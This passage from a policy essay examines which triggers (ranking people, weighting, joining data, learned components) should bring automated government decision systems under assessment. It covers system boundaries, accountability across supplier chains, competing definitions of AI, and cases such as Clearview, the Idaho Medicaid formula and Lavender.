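| Two clubs' mailing lists, merged to remove duplicates | Only if software estimates the match weights | Disputed in that case | No: it affects only who gets a newsletter | No | Yes |
| A dashboard of disease cases by district | Only if it forecasts from past cases | Only if it forecasts | Yes: officials send vaccines where counts are high | No: it compares districts | Yes: links hospital and laboratory records so that nobody counts twice |
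| A search for one police file by name | No | No | No: the officer reads the file | No, unless it sorts near-matches | No: one database |

The overdue-invoice list meets the weight and ranking triggers just as Northmere's map does. Both sort named people by a fixed rule, and staff work down the list. The invoice list leads to a phone call about a bill, while Northmere's leads to a police visit. Nothing in the software distinguishes the two, so the trigger has to mention the consequence. An electricity company that used the same invoice list to choose whom to disconnect would deserve closer attention.

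Requiring two conditions at once also makes a rule narrower. A rule that applied only to systems that both rank people and join data would cover the six systems in the first table, though ELITE only probably and Hesse's platform only for some uses. It would cover none of the harmless ones. But it is easy to write a rule that fits ten examples, and this one may not sort other systems as well.

*Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) describes American police databases of suspected gang members, which this rule would probably miss. The police in Providence, Rhode Island, used to score people on fourteen weighted criteria and add anyone who reached ten points to the database. Admitting gang membership was worth ten points. Officers added up the points themselves, and a database like this can run on one department's own records. Yet people can lose housing, a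 job or a place at school because of an entry. The same rule would cover a charity that looks up house prices to decide which donors to ask first.

A broad trigger for assessment creates a lot of unnecessary work because harmless programs greatly outnumber the others. Suppose a city runs 1,000 programs that use personal data, and 20 of them need scrutiny. If the trigger covers all 20 and 30% of the other 980, the city has to assess 314 programs, 94% of them harmless. At a week per assessment, this would take one employee about six years.

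The amount of work also depends on what the rule requires, which is why Richardson proposes two definitions. The broad one covers any tool that uses computation to help with government decisions, and names 25 activities they perform, including listing, merging and calculating. It is meant for research, task forces and public lists of systems in use. The narrow one covers software that aids or replaces government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. It is meant for bans, audits and other heavy duties. If listing a program takes an hour, the city could list all 314 in about eight weeks, then assess only those that meet the narrow definition.

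Richardson would exempt email spam filters, because they classify messages but do not inform decisions about the public. Richardson would not give accounting software a blanket exemption, because agencies also use it to plan layoffs and cuts to services. This treatment is consistent, but it requires someone to find out how staff use each accounting package.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, some US state bills would require impact assessments for every decision system that government agencies use. The group advises legislators to define the particular systems that concern them. Assessing only those systems would be cheaper, but legislators would have to identify them in advance.

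### Where the system ends

A trigger that applies to the assembled system needs a rule for which components belong to that system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes that an AI system consists of one or more AI models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. A database that a model retrieves information from is part of the system if the developer has integrated it.

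This definition is for neural networks such as language models. In Northmere, it would cover the linkage software, the points rule and the map, since the configuration connects them all to the language model. It would probably cover the housing register too. But the register gets its arrears data from the city's finance department, which gets its payment records from banks, and the definition has no obvious stopping point.

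Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that chains like this are now normal in software. Even a home thermostat may rely on a weather service that relies on other people's thermometers. Each participant can usually see only a step or two along the chain, a limit Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon. They suggest concentrating on the parts that are key to the outcome rather than those that could be swapped without affecting it. A rented server could be swapped this way, but a points rule could not.

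The swap test is inconclusive for the address copier. Clerks could replace it without changing the list if both copied correctly, but a bad copier would change the list. A stricter test would include every part whose errors could change who appears on the map. That would cover the copier and the registers, but also the banks, because a lost payment looks like arrears. A workable boundary probably has to depend on control as well, and include a part only if the police can inspect, configure or replace it. The banks would then be outside, and the police would have to verify arrears before acting on them.

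Companies can, however, arrange who controls each component and use the boundaries between components as a defence. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial-recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected that it violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm was neutral because it was separate from the database of numerical face codes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* reports that Clearview could continue in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, and attributes this mainly to differences in privacy law. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the argument works, but it does show a company defending its system by describing it as separate components.

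Public registers of government algorithms raise the same question in a milder form. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites an argument that the unit of disclosure should be the whole decision-making system rather than the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. By that standard, an entry for ELITE would have to describe the map and the sources of its addresses, which the Department of Homeland Security's entry leaves out.

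### Who answers for the whole

Suppose Northmere's pipeline has four processing steps and each gets 2% of entries wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all four steps process an entry correctly is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. On a list of 500 people, about 39 entries contain an error, even though every supplier can truthfully report a 2% error rate. If the steps fail on the same difficult records, such as names that clerks often misspell, fewer entries are wrong, but the errors affect the same people at every step.

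No supplier can measure the combined rate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once somebody uses the result. Suppliers also keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

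Cobbe and colleagues criticised the EU's proposed AI Act because a customer that used a system for a new purpose would have become responsible for how the developer had trained and tested it, while the developer would have had no duties. They expected some customers to promise compliance that they could never check. The right to documents in the final Act only partly solves this problem, because a developer can easily exclude it.

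They find data-protection law more realistic. It places the main duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly accepted that several parties can share this role, even if some never have access to the data, and that who counts as a controller depends more on the facts than on the contract. Northmere's police and city council could both be controllers. But joint controllers have to agree on who does what, which is difficult for companies that do not know of each other. Large cloud firms also tend to claim in their contracts that they only follow the customer's instructions.

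Later proposals divide responsibility more finely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes considering each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, and argues that naming one owner does not make that owner responsible for layers it cannot control. It also notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. That helps a victim if the language model is defective, but not if every part works as its maker promised and the combination fails.

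The police force is the best candidate in Northmere. It chose the combination, it is the only party that can compare the finished list with what officers find at the door, and administrative law already makes it responsible for the visits. Suppliers would have to give it the error rates and known weaknesses of their parts, and the force could demand these before signing. A small company would have less success, because big cloud providers usually offer non-negotiable contracts.

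It is hard to say how often public bodies assemble systems like this. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), Brown explains that even an organisation that builds its own AI often depends on a complex network of suppliers. But *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds relatively little research documenting who supplies whom.

### When somebody adds a data source later

Suppose the police start without the housing register, and 2,000 people have seven, eight or nine points. The city then connects the register, which adds three points for anyone in arrears. If 15% of these people are in arrears, 300 more people reach the ten-point threshold.

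Adding a new data source does not set off most triggers, because the pipeline has the same learned component as before, it already ranked people, and its output already influenced decisions. A trigger based on joining data is the exception. Each new source is a new join, so a rule could require a fresh check each time.

The sources may also differ from one person to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe chains that form as data pass through them, as when one service detects a face in a video and then sends it to a second service for identification. Similarly, Northmere's pipeline might consult number-plate records only for people who already have ten points. An assessor who watched it process a resident with fewer points would not see that source, so the police would need to record every source the pipeline can call, including those it rarely uses.

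*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) warns that accountability can fail when a public system changes but its documentation does not. It suggests contract terms, offered as templates rather than existing practice, under which vendors would supply evidence with every release and keep their tests repeatable. Such terms would not help in this case because no vendor released anything. The police would have to rerun their tests after adding a source or a new field about people, though not after each day's new entries. They would also have to compare the results with those of the last assessed version. If they compared them only with the previous week's results, a long series of small additions might never count as a change.

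### The argument over definitions

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that researchers and policy documents define AI differently. Of the 98 AI researchers in their first survey, 80% agreed at least somewhat that automatic number-plate readers are AI, and 74% said the same of software that compares booking photos. City employees in an earlier study had not defined either as AI. Of 40 policy documents, 15 gave no definition, and most of the definitions in the others compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues worried that such definitions would draw attention to future machines and away from systems already in use.

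They recommended the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It covered any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. Northmere's points rule and map would meet it, and the overdue-invoice list might too. The OECD's newer wording, which the EU's definition closely follows, requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and the points rule probably does not do this.

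Schuett concludes that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He tests existing definitions against six requirements for legal definitions and finds that they cover too much, miss too much and are too vague. He would define scope by the sources of risk: how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Combining these makes a rule more precise, as in his example of a rule for police facial recognition based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). But each added condition also gives systems another way to fall outside the rule. If a rule on police risk scores applied only to supervised learning, Northmere's hand-written points would be exempt.

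This may not trouble Schuett much, since he writes that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. EPIC, the US privacy group, argues that a simpler system can be just as harmful or inaccurate. Richardson cites a case that supports EPIC. In Idaho, a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut benefits under Medicaid, a public health coverage program, by 20–30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court found the cuts unconstitutional. Schuett has a point that a spreadsheet formula is easier to inspect than a trained model, but this one came to light only through a class action.

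Others, such as the critics of the European Commission's first definition whom Poretschkin cites, want AI law to stay narrow. Lawmakers have a legal reason for restraint, because EU law requires that measures go no further than their objectives require. They also have a practical reason, since rules on the quality of training data, for instance, are of little use for a points table that was not trained.

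Supporters of narrow AI law can also point out that other laws already deal with simple software. A human-rights case ended SyRI, data-protection law applied to SCHUFA, and Germany's constitution limited Hesse's platform. EU data-protection law also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, whatever technique is used, and the directive on police data has a similar rule.

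The weakness of leaving simple software to other laws is that courts usually act after the harm is done, as they did with Robodebt, and organisations need not publish their data-protection assessments. The approach also depends on those other laws existing, so it is much stronger in the EU than in the United States, which has no general federal data-protection law. If Northmere were American, its search for guns would fall outside both the 1988 matching law and the federal AI memoranda.

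### Lavender

In April 2024, press reports described Lavender, an Israeli army tool, as an AI system that had identified thousands of people in Gaza as targets. According to Fortune (2024), unnamed intelligence officers said the list was so long that they spent only seconds verifying each one, mostly by confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

The army replied that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It added that Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. In a statement reported in The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*, it also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts".

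If true, the army's reply would mean that neither AI trigger is met, but outsiders cannot check it. How much weight Lavender's results carried depends on how carefully people reviewed them, which is also disputed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, refers to reports of cursory checks lasting under a minute, and suggests automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tiredness as likely causes. Whether Lavender ranks people is closer to settled, since the army says it produces current information on "military operatives", but the army could still argue that analysts, not the software, decide who is one.

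Only joining makes the dispute irrelevant. Cross-referencing intelligence sources about individuals is joining personal data, so the army's own description would meet the trigger.

An exemption for armed forces would remove this advantage. Israel is not bound by EU law, but if an EU country's army used Lavender solely for military purposes, the AI Act would not apply, whichever of the five triggers the Act used. International humanitarian law would still govern each attack, whether the army called the software a database or a system.
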